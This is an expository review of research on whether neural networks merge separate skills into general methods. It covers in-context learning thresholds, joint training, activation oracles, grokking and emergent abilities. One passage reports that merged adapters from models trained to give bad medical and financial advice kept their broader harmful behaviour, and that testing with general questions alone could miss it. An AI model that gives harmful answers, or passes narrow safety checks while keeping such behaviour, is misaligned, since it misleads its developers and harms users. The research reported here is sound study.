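Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated where the change should happen in a much simpler network. Linear attention keeps a simplified form of a transformer's attention and leaves out most of what surrounds it, and for regression it can be reduced to one learned table of numbers. The network averages the example inputs, each multiplied by its output, and uses the table to turn this average into a prediction. (It also uses the average squared output, which matters less.)

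Let d be the number of coefficients in each task and k the number of training tasks. Lu and colleagues measure generalisation by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. When d is large, prompts are long and training data are plentiful, this gap is

(1 − k/d) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if k is less than d, and 0 if k is greater than d

where ρ is the variance of the noise and c compares the amount of training data with the length of the prompts. Without noise, the gap is just 1 − k/d. With 100 coefficients, it is 0.5 for 50 tasks, 0.1 for 90 tasks, and zero from 100 tasks onwards. The reason is roughly that 50 tasks can point in at most 50 independent directions, so training provides no evidence about the other 50.

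The gap therefore changes slope abruptly at k = d but does not jump. With prompts of ordinary length, the slope changes smoothly, and when the number of tasks k is large, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/k. A model that only memorised its training tasks would need a number of tasks exponential in d to do as well. Parts of the derivation rely on plausible but unproved steps, which the researchers checked against simulations.

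For the eight coefficients in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, the formula predicts the change at eight tasks, about two thousand times too low. This is unsurprising because the learned table has 72 entries, enough to store only nine tasks. A full transformer can store many more tasks and keep using them for longer. The theory predicts scaling better, since the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of coefficients in both kinds of network.

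The simple network in this calculation uses the same procedure on both sides of the corner, and only the numbers in its table differ. A clear change in test results therefore does not prove that one method has replaced another.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more general explanation. They treat a network's output as a blend of two predictions, one from remembered tasks and one from the general method. The share given to memory depends on how much it lowers the loss and how much more complicated it is:

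log odds of memory = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training tasks is with memorization than with the general method, and ΔC is how much more complex memorization is. The values of γ, α and a third constant inside ΔC come from fitting the formula to real networks. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and measuring the compressed size, a practical version of description length. Each new task lengthens the list of memorized tasks but doesn't change the size of the general method.

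A small change in either quantity can reverse the preference. For example, if γ is 1, α is ½ and training stops at step 10,000, ΔL is multiplied by 100.

| Loss advantage of memory, ΔL | Extra complexity of memory, ΔC | Log odds | Share given to memory | Step at which memory overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 46 | 50 − 46 = +4 | 98% | 8,500 |
| 0.50 | 54 | 50 − 54 = −4 | 2% | 11,700 |
| 0.42 | 46 | 42 − 46 = −4 | 2% | 12,000 |

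Making memory 17% more complex, or cutting its loss advantage by 16%, reduces its share from 98% to 2%. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend on a small difference between two large quantities. Adding tasks changes both quantities in favour of the general method. Memory becomes more complex because its list is longer, and its loss advantage shrinks because a longer list more closely resembles the full range of tasks. The formula can also accommodate the effect of capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted penalty on complexity.

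The formula fits very well with only three adjustable constants. The researchers tested it on regression, classification and guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn so far. In each case, the share it predicted for memory correlated at 0.98 or higher with how close the network's outputs were to those expected from memory. The measure of complexity is the weakest part. In three of the classification conditions, it failed when there were few tasks, and the researchers had to multiply the estimated size of the general method by five to get a good fit. The formula describes only outputs, so a good fit cannot show that a network contains two separate circuits.

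### General methods that fade

The last column of the table implies that if ΔL stays above zero, adding tasks only delays the point at which memorization overtakes the general method. A network that has found a general method may therefore lose it if training continues.

He and colleagues saw this in a six-layer network trained on 256 tasks, which got better at new tasks and then worse again. Their shallower networks did not lose the ability this way, probably because they had less room to memorise. Raventós and colleagues saw it in their small transformer below the threshold, where predictions approached ridge regression and then moved away. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before the predictions began to move away. Above the threshold, the predictions were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps, so the researchers concluded that the network was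 settling on the general method in that case.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because Raventós and colleagues tracked only the network's distance from ridge regression. In Wurgaft and colleagues' own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to both ridge regression and memorisation at once, and it approached memorisation faster. If the two strategies' predictions are 10 units apart, for example, a network's distance from ridge regression might fall from 6 units to 5.5 while its distance from memorisation falls from 9 to 6. Approaching ridge regression therefore doesn't show that memorisation has stopped.

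That correction seems right, but their suggestion that memorisation would probably prevail eventually at every number of tasks they tried is less certain. They extrapolate from runs of 100,000 steps, and with a constant learning rate some of their networks levelled off before fully memorising the tasks. They also accept that memorisation might never prevail if the two strategies gave nearly the same predictions.

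More recent work suggests two thresholds in the number of tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which the chance of each symbol depends only on the one before. Each task is a different table of these chances. Below the lower threshold, the network memorises the tables. Between the two thresholds, it learns the general method and later loses it, and halving the distance to the upper threshold makes the method last about four times as long. The researchers hypothesise that above the upper threshold the method lasts for ever, because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the tables.

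### Which tasks as well as how many

In the regression experiments described so far, researchers drew training tasks from the same range as the test tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the range out of training. They used regressions with ten coefficients, scaled so that each task is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. All the training tasks lay within a certain angle of one chosen point, and an angle of 180 degrees would cover the whole sphere.

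The network did well only on the part of the sphere it had trained on until that part reached about 120 degrees, after which it did about equally well everywhere. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees. Although 120 degrees is only two thirds of the range, a cap of that size covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, because most of the surface lies near the equator. A cap of 135 degrees covers more than 99%. Even so, the excluded tasks were far from any training task. The best strategy for the training tasks alone would have done badly on them, so the network must have learned something more general.

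The specialised networks beat ordinary line-fitting on tasks from their own range when the prompt contained only a few examples, because they had already learned roughly what those tasks were like. A model that replaces separate solutions with a general method can lose this advantage, but *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) suggests that the loss need not be large. Training on more tasks narrowed the gap between trained and new tasks for two kinds of learner. The one with a fixed representation of its inputs got worse at trained tasks as it improved on new ones, while the one that could learn its own representation mostly improved on new tasks without getting worse at trained ones.

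Training on more tasks can even raise a model's error. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the linear-attention theory to training tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. Adding training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks varied in the same way, but could raise it when the test tasks lay mostly in directions that were rare in training. No single number of tasks can therefore serve as a threshold for models in general. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into countable tasks.

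### Jumps between networks and jumps within one

A threshold in the number of tasks comes from comparing separate networks, so it doesn't imply that any of them improved suddenly during training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for example, the loss on new tasks rose during training when networks were trained on few tasks, but fell steadily when they were trained on many.

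Other networks do improve suddenly during training. Kirsch and colleagues trained one on 65,536 tasks, and its loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer, and larger batches made it shorter. Giving one version of the labels a larger share of the training removed the plateau, and the network went smoothly from memorising to general learning. The number of tasks was therefore enough to produce a general method, but did not by itself determine whether the method appeared suddenly.

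Gibson and colleagues show most clearly what such a jump consists of. Early in training, their networks predict each symbol from how often it has appeared in the prompt. This method is general but crude, because it ignores the order of the symbols. When there are enough tasks, the networks then abruptly learn a better method, which is to find earlier appearances of the current symbol and check what came next. Above the lower threshold, the time this takes does not depend on the number of tasks. The jump is therefore from one general method to another, and memorised tasks play no part in it.

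### Were there separate skills to merge?

Memorised regression tasks are better candidates for a merger than the memorised sums in grokking experiments. A network that has stored a task's regression coefficients can apply them to new inputs, so each stored task counts as a skill. If a network learned thousands of these skills and then replaced them all with ridge regression, that would be a full merger. The network could also solve more tasks, because ridge regression works on tasks that none of the stored coefficients fit.

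Most of the evidence suggests that the general method forms instead of the separate skills. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, networks with enough tasks skipped memorisation entirely. Raventós and colleagues compared their networks with one that got a new task in every prompt and so had no fixed set of tasks to memorise. Above the threshold, the learning curves were very similar to that network's. A straight line between the two sets of final weights also didn't pass through much worse networks, whereas below about 2¹³ tasks it passed through weights with a much higher loss. The similarity above the threshold would be hard to explain if some of the networks had first memorised thousands of tasks and then lost that memory.

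Networks trained on a moderate number of tasks learn the general method first and later come to rely on separate memories instead, which is the reverse of a merger. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a related order when tasks share some parts. Networks learned the shared parts first and then learned the distinct parts much faster.

He and colleagues come closest to claiming a merger. They write that their network first learns to solve the training tasks and later develops its general method "by combining the solved tasks". They have the order right, but their circuit analysis doesn't show that the network combines solved tasks. It shows that the finished networks multiply and add the examples in the prompt, which is different from combining remembered values of a and b. The general method would work the same way if the network had never solved the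 training tasks separately. Their smallest network went straight from memorising its training set to solving new tasks, without a phase in which it could handle new pairs only on trained tasks.

The memory strategy may use one shared circuit rather than thousands of separate ones. Its formula applies the same steps to every task on a list. In their networks, Gibson and colleagues found a shared circuit that summarises the prompt and uses the summary to retrieve the matching table. The general method uses a different circuit, which is also shared across tasks, so a network that switches from looking tasks up to working them out replaces one shared circuit with another.

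## What training tasks together adds

The tasks in those experiments were all variants of one kind, such as regressions with different coefficients, whereas language models train on very different kinds of task. Training on different kinds of task together sometimes adds a great deal that separate training would not, but it can also slow the network's learning. Very little of the evidence shows two fully learned skills merging into one.

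### Plateaus that other tasks shorten

In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained 12-layer transformers to work out a hidden function from examples in the prompt. One task was linear regression with ten hidden coefficients. Another was sparse parity, in which each of the ten inputs is 1 or −1 and the output is the product of the inputs in two or three hidden positions. Networks trained on tasks like these usually plateau for a long time and then learn quickly.

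The researchers trained networks on many combinations of six tasks, with three random starting points for each. The table gives the average number of training steps, in thousands, before a network left the plateau on each task.

| Task | Alone | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks | 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, two positions | over 1,000 | 26.5 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
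| Sparse parity, three positions | over 1,000 | 60.3 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Linear regression | 35.6 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear regression on three of the ten inputs | 33.8 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Quadratic regression | 17.1 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Linear regression with negative outputs halved | 9.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Training tasks together changed the results on sparse parity the most. There are only 45 possible pairs of hidden positions, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a dozen examples would nearly always identify the right pair. The prompts held up to 120 examples, so the network trained on parity alone had enough information, but after a million steps it still had not learned to use it.

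Extra data cannot explain the shorter plateaus. Every training step used 64 prompts regardless of the number of tasks, so each task in a mix of six got about a sixth of them. Linear regression left its plateau after about 20,000 linear regression prompts in that mix, compared with about 2.3 million when trained alone. Training tasks together also shortened plateaus when one task got half the prompts and four others got an eighth each, and when two other kinds of network replaced transformers.

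A task with real words gave a similar result. The network had to work out from examples which of four listed words to pick. When it trained on this task alone, it stayed on the plateau for over 180,000 steps. It left after 3,200 steps when it also trained on a version with two words.

Kirsch and colleagues found that more tasks made the plateau longer, but their tasks were all scrambled versions of the same digits. Kim and colleagues drew a new function for every prompt and varied the number of task types. The plateau may well get longer with more tasks of the same type and shorter with more types.

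### Something learned once

Kim and colleagues suggest that the hard part of each task is a structure the tasks share, and that training on several tasks makes this structure easier to learn. To test this, they trained a network on one task until it left the plateau and then switched it to another. The second plateau was shorter than a new network's, as expected if the network had already learned the shared structure.

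A network on the plateau already recognises which kind of task the prompt contains and gives the best answer possible without using the particular examples. On two-position parity, it gives the answer that most of the 45 pairs would give, which is right about 55% of the time. It has not yet learned to work out the specific function from the examples, so the common structure is probably part of a procedure for doing that.

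Nobody has identified the procedure. An obvious candidate was the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier appearance of the current item and copies the item that followed it. The researchers trained networks on a lookup task that an induction head solves, then switched them to the other tasks, but the plateaus did not get significantly shorter.

Training two tasks together can also help only one of them. In one test, the network had to continue sequences produced by a random automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states according to fixed rules. Training on quadratic regression at the same time shortened the plateau on regression but not on the automaton task. The automaton task may contain the common structure plus a harder part that can't be learned from regression.

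These results support part of the argument about mergers. A structure shared by several tasks made parity learnable, which a million steps of separate training had not done. The gain was also sudden, because learning was as fast as ever once the plateau ended. A developer who added one new kind of data to a training mix could see an ability appear in an apparently unrelated area. But the shared structure did not replace separate skills, because a network on the plateau has not yet solved any of the tasks.

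### A common map of the inputs

Joint training can also make new tasks easier to learn. Johnston and Fusi's *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* gives the example of berries that vary in colour and shape. An animal that has learned to tell red berries apart by shape can easily apply the same distinction to blue ones if its brain represents shape the same way whatever the colour.

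Their networks received inputs that scrambled five hidden variables into a pattern with about 190 dimensions. Each training task divided the inputs into two categories with a straight cut through the space of the five variables, and a network learned several such tasks at once. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier for a new category to the network's internal activity, using inputs from one half of the space, and tested it on the other half.

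A network trained on one task did badly because it had discarded nearly everything except the answer to that task. With eight tasks, the new classifier was right more than 90% of the time. With nine, a similar method could recover the values of the five variables quite accurately, although the network had been trained only on which side of a cut each input was on. After ten tasks, the network's representation let a classifier learn a new category from almost as few examples as it would have needed with direct access to the variables.

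If ten tasks all depend on the same five variables, their ten answers reflect only about five independent quantities. Training strengthens whatever helps many tasks at once, so those five quantities come to dominate the representation. In Lu and colleagues' theory of in-context regression, the change similarly occurs when the number of tasks reaches the number of coefficients.

The tasks therefore have to be related. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not recover the variables, however many tasks they learned. Adding 45 grid tasks to 15 ordinary ones weakened the common map only moderately. The ordinary tasks reinforced each other, while each grid task needed its own small correction.

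Each task in these networks still has its own final step, which computes an answer from the shared map. Llama's calendar sums show the same kind of partial sharing. The map became more complete as the number of tasks rose from one to ten, with no sign of a sudden improvement when the last task was added.

### An ability that neither task teaches

The best measurement of a superadditive ability comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on several kinds of question. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone was positive. Others were about a model's instructions, such as what tone it was told to take. They then tested the oracles on a game outside this training. Another model had learned to hint at a secret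 word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from that model's activity.

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Luca Zhou and Emanuele Rodolà compared an oracle trained on both kinds of question with two oracles trained on one kind each. All three were versions of the open model Qwen3-8B. Neither single-task oracle named the secret word more than 9.5% of the time, while the joint oracle named it 23.7% of the time, more than the two single-task scores combined. But on the yes-or-no questions, one of the single-task oracles did as well as the joint one.

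Each oracle consists of the same base model plus an adapter, a compact set of changes to its weights. Developers often combine skills by averaging the changes from several adapters, which needs no further training. Zhou and Rodolà tried many ways of doing this with the two single-task oracles. The merged oracles' accuracy at naming the word ranged from 6.2% to 12.6%, and the best was about half as accurate as the joint oracle.

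Averaging adapters falls short when joint training changes the model in a direction that no combination of them can reach. Suppose one adapter moves the model due east and the other due north. No weighted combination of the two can move it up. If joint training moves the model 6 units east, 6 north and 11 up, the best combination matches only the east and north parts, which account for 72 of the total squared length of 193 (36 + 36 + 121), or 37%.

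That is the actual figure for Qwen3-8B, though the real space has far more dimensions. On a second model, Gemma-2-9B, the best combination of the two single-task changes matched 30%. These changes were nearly at right angles on both models, so they were not cancelling each other out. Most of the change from joint training lay in directions that neither of them covered. Letting the weighting vary across parts of the network raised the figures only to 40% and 33%.

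When the researchers added only the missing part to the base model, the model named none of the secret words. But when they gradually added it to the best combination, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 23.7% and stayed within 1.4 points of a straight line. A gain can therefore be larger than what the parts produce separately and still appear gradually, with no threshold.

The straight line connects two sets of finished weights, and training may not have followed it. The ability could have appeared abruptly while the joint oracle was training, and finding out would require checkpoints from that run.

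Some of the gap between 9.5% and 23.7% could also be due to the amount of training data. Karvonen and colleagues had 336,000 yes-or-no examples and 64,000 about instructions, so training on both sets means training on more examples. Variety does seem to help by itself. When they kept the total at 400,000 examples but gave 60% of them to a third task, predicting nearby text from a model's activity, most results improved. These results improved further when they used all one million examples of the three tasks, so quantity seems to help too.

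The geometry is also hard to interpret without a control, because two adapters trained on identical data from different random starting points can end up pointing in quite different directions. Some of the 63% that averaging could not reach may therefore reflect the starting point rather than joint training. Retraining a single-task oracle from a new random starting point and measuring how much of it lies outside the same two directions would help to separate these effects.

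Finally, the experiment did not look for circuits. The joint oracle may have merged its two skills or only composed them.

Averaging works much better when both models already have the ability. Zhou and Rodolà averaged a model trained to give bad medical advice with one trained to give risky financial advice. Both models had also begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The averages kept 83% to 96% of this wider misbehaviour, while an equal average with a harmless adapter kept at most 1%.

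Smaller doses of the harmless adapter reduced general misbehaviour more than the original kind. In one case, a model with 40% of the harmless adapter kept 10% of its general misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. A developer who tested such a model only with general questions could easily conclude that it was safe.

### Three operations in one network

Small arithmetic networks are better for studying mergers because researchers know what the separate solutions look like. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on multiplication, sums of squares (x² + y²) and addition, all modulo 97. The operations shared every layer except the last. The table shows when the network first reached 90% accuracy on unseen cases.

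| Training | Weight decay | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, run 1 | 1.0 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| Together, run 2 | 1.0 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| Together, run 3 | 1.0 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |
| Together, run 3 | 0.3 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 47,800 |
| Each alone, three runs | 1.0 | 2,600–3,000 | 2,000–2,500 | 2,500–3,100 |

In the first run, the model seems to learn the three operations separately. In the others, it seems to learn them more nearly at once, especially with weaker weight decay. Neither pattern shows whether the operations share a method. Three unrelated circuits could become visible at about the same time if weight decay removed the memorised answers to all three operations together.

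Training the operations together also made each of them roughly four to twelve times slower to learn. Kim and colleagues found the opposite. A shortage of data can't be the reason for the slowdown, because every pair of numbers came with the answers to all three operations. A likely explanation is that the in-context tasks shared their hardest part, while addition and multiplication need the numbers arranged in different orders around the circle.

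Xu found signs of this competition. At a weight decay of 0.5, the changes that would improve one operation were nearly unrelated to those that would improve another, and sometimes opposed them. The output layers for the three operations also read from almost completely different directions in the shared layers.

Xu could rebuild a working network from only three to eight directions of change in its weights, and networks trained on three operations needed no more directions than those trained on two. This is weak evidence that the operations share a method, or anything else besides space in the network, because each direction is a change to all of the roughly 300,000 weights at once. The whole difference between the first and last checkpoints is a single direction, and it contains everything the network learned, however many separate circuits that includes.

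A follow-up by Xu (2026), *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, gives more direct evidence. The sum of squares can be written as (x + y)² − 2xy, so a network could build it from addition and multiplication. Xu nudged the weights in the main directions of recent training and recorded which inputs were affected most. In the addition network, the effect rose and fell in a wave that went round the circle about 26 times. The share of the pattern that matched this wave was 9% when a network learned the sum of squares alone and 20% when it learned all three operations together.

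This suggests that the sum-of-squares network reused something from addition. The reuse was partial at best, since features built from both addition and multiplication explained only 16% of the variation in how the network responded to the nudges. Xu did not test whether switching off the addition wave would make the network worse at computing the sum of squares.

### Which parts can be shared

Transplanting parts between networks gives a better idea of what two operations could have in common. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) took parts from networks that had already grokked one operation, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on another operation. They used a one-layer transformer and arithmetic modulo 97.

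Addition and subtraction networks each learned faster with the other's representation of the numbers. Transferring number representations between either of these and a multiplication network hindered learning, but transferring the middle layers between addition and multiplication networks sped it up in both directions.

This is roughly what one would expect if multiplication is addition with the numbers relabeled. A network that learned both operations could then, in principle, use one adder for both, with a separate list of positions for each.

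A failed transplant is harder to interpret. Middle layers from one subtraction network did not work even in a new subtraction network. The new network had to learn a representation that suited the frozen layers, and evidently couldn't. So two operations may use the same method even if their layers are not interchangeable.

Networks did not obviously benefit from learning addition, subtraction and multiplication together. Each operation alone needed only 30% of its table for training, but the mixture needed more. In the mixtures that succeeded, Furuta and colleagues found the patterns typical of all three operations side by side. Addition and subtraction looked alike by one measure, and multiplication was the slowest to improve. In Xu's mixture, multiplication was usually the fastest, so which operation lags seems to depend on what else the network is learning.

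One mixture did make a hard task learnable from less data. Networks trained on x² + xy + y² alone failed to generalise from 30% of the table and barely did so from 80%. Networks also trained on x² + y² and (x + y)² generalised on all three tasks from 30%. Furuta and colleagues take this to mean that the three tasks need the same representation.

A network could also solve the hard task more simply, by computing the two easy answers separately and averaging them, without merging the skills. With x = 2 and y = 3, for example, the easy answers are 13 and 25, and their average is 19, which is 4 + 6 + 9. Switching off the part of the network that computes x² + y² would help to tell whether it works this way. If it does, it should then get the hard task wrong but still compute (x + y)² correctly.

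## Other causes of a sudden gain

A model can improve suddenly without merging any skills. The test may give credit only for perfect answers. The model may also begin to chain skills that stay separate, acquire one component it lacked, or have had a lucky random start. Researchers have observed all of these causes in language models but have not yet observed merging, so anyone who attributes a sudden gain to merging has to rule them out first.

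### Scoring

Much of the debate about sudden gains goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected tests on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. On a set of short sums, GPT-3 stayed near zero until it had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design, but Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later passed with 540 billion weights. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

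Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes n steps and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model's chance of getting credit is pⁿ.

| Accuracy on each step | All ten steps right | All fifty steps right |
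|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

If each row were a larger model, the first column would show steady improvement, while the last would show almost none and then a sudden jump. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition by how many digits were right, the improvement with size looked gradual and predictable. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", as it would be if merging skills produced new abilities.

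Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise steady progress. They found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still close to chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because some were on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category.

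Scoring a model on which option it picks is also all-or-nothing. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 35% scores zero on that question, but a small shift in those probabilities can earn it full marks. For average accuracy to jump, though, the model has to start getting many questions right at about the same model size. In grokking, the answers to unseen sums become correct together because they all depend on one rule. Scoring alone doesn't explain why answers to unrelated questions would also become correct together.

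Smoother measures have removed some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined checkpoints on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test. It replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. Both measures still improved markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues found that retrained copies of a small model fell into two groups on MMLU even when measured by loss, which sometimes revealed groups that accuracy had hidden. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accepted that some jumps may be real.

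Even a smooth measure can make a gain look more sudden than it is. If a model's loss on the right word falls steadily from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, the probability it gives that word rises from 0.2% to 2% to 14% to 100%. Loss is therefore a safer check than probability. The probability curves that Baherwani and colleagues plotted for Pythia may exaggerate the gain in this way, which is one reason their transplant experiment matters more than the curves.

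Scoring is the easiest of these explanations to test, since researchers can rescore old answers without training any models. If scores rise gradually when answers get partial credit, there is no sudden gain for a merger to explain. The skills might still have merged gradually, but researchers would have no reason to infer this from the test results.

### Skills that work together but stay separate

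The same arithmetic can describe a real gain. If working code takes ten correct steps, a programmer has little use for a model that gets all ten right 11% of the time, but a lot of use for one that does so 90% of the time. A model that improves from 11% to 90% has gained a valuable ability, even though none of its skills improved suddenly and no two of them merged.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained small networks to draw simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, and left some combinations out of training. A network might see large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles, and then have to draw a small blue triangle. It could do so only once it could control all three features. Accuracy on the new combination depended on the product of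 the accuracies on the separate features, so it stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply. Combinations that differed from the training pictures in more features took longer to appear.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, made a similar argument about text. They assume that each piece of text requires several skills drawn at random from a long list, and that a model makes fewer mistakes on these skills as its loss falls. A model that halves its error rate on single skills can combine roughly twice as many with the same rate of success. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time on each skill gets ten in a row right about 90% of the time, and a model that is right 99.5% of the time gets twenty in a row right about as often. They estimate that doubling the number of skills a model can combine takes about a tenfold increase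 in scale.

This theory predicts much of what people hope for from mergers, including success on combinations of skills that never appeared in training. A list of 1,000 skills contains more than 8 trillion sets of five, so a model that can handle most of them must be handling many it never saw. But the theory predicts that this ability grows steadily with model size and does not appear suddenly at any particular size.

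Both arguments assume that a model with the right skills can combine them. Recent experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, show that this is often false. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B 25 operations on strings of letters, such as removing the vowels or sorting the characters. Each had a meaningless name like func_16, so the model could not guess what it did. They then trained copies of the model further in different ways and tested each copy on chains of operations that had not appeared in this later training.

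| Further training | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-operation problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-operation problems | 64% | 27% |
| What 90% accuracy on each operation would predict | 81% | 73% |

The copy trained on single operations reached about 90% on them, so the product rule predicts far better results on chains than the copy achieved. In more than half of its answers to three-operation problems, it ignored the chain entirely, for example by analysing only one of the operations, and in most of the rest it misread how the operations fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of operations, the model no longer ignored the chain, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes within a single operation.

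Chaining also carried over to a different kind of problem. In the game Countdown, the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both Countdown and the string task, then had it practise chaining only on strings. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers was 35%, compared with 17% without the practice. A model that had practised chaining but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

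So the model seems to have learned a general way of chaining operations that works on both strings and numbers. Like a merged skill, it applies to more than one kind of task, but it added to the model's skills without replacing any of them. The experiment measured only answers, so the two kinds of chain may also run through different circuits.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how abrupt this kind of gain can be. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round so that 9 becomes 2. In that order, they turn 41728 into 17284 and then 47284. Each model performed each operation almost perfectly by itself, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

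After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48%. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives, and those few lucky answers were apparently enough. Tests before this stage would have shown zero for all three models and given no warning that one was about to improve.

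A few worked examples removed the obstacle for the other two.

| Worked examples of mixed problems | Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Qu also trained models on the first operation alone and then on 300 mixed examples. After reinforcement learning, these models solved 17% to 40% of the mixed problems. Before reinforcement learning, they could already use the second operation inside some chains, even though they got nearly every question about that operation alone wrong. A model can therefore fail a test of a single skill and still have that skill, which makes it harder to show what the model could do before its skills merged.

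Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributes. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on separate mathematical skills raised accuracy on each, often above 69%, but mostly did not help with problems that needed two of them. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, argue that models learn to compose from worked examples and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability without extending it to deeper chains. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. Their model went from 1% to 15% on chains of four operations after practising only shorter ones. Qu's results may explain part of the disagreement, because Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-operation problems before reinforcement learning and so had some successes to build on.

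Models can also improve quickly by learning when to use methods they already have. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied models solving problems in arithmetic modulo 11. In some problems, the model had to find the result of several steps from a starting number. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. One method works forwards through the steps and the other works backwards from the result. A model taught only the forward method got nearly all of the first kind right but only 60–65% of the second. A model taught both chose between them at random, so its overall accuracy was no better, at about 80%.

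During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models with a single method then levelled off at 50–60%, while the model with both rapidly passed 95% by matching each problem to the method that suited it. This model keeps its methods apart more strictly than before, although from outside the change looks just like a merger, because a model with two skills suddenly becomes good at everything.

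Researchers could distinguish these cases from a merger by damaging one skill. If func_15 and func_16 are only chained, breaking the circuit for func_15 should leave func_16 working on its own.

### One missing component

An ability may need several parts, and a model may have all but one. When the model gains the last part, the ability appears at once. The best evidence for this in language models comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who transplanted attention patterns between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. They could do this because an attention pattern can be copied on its own.

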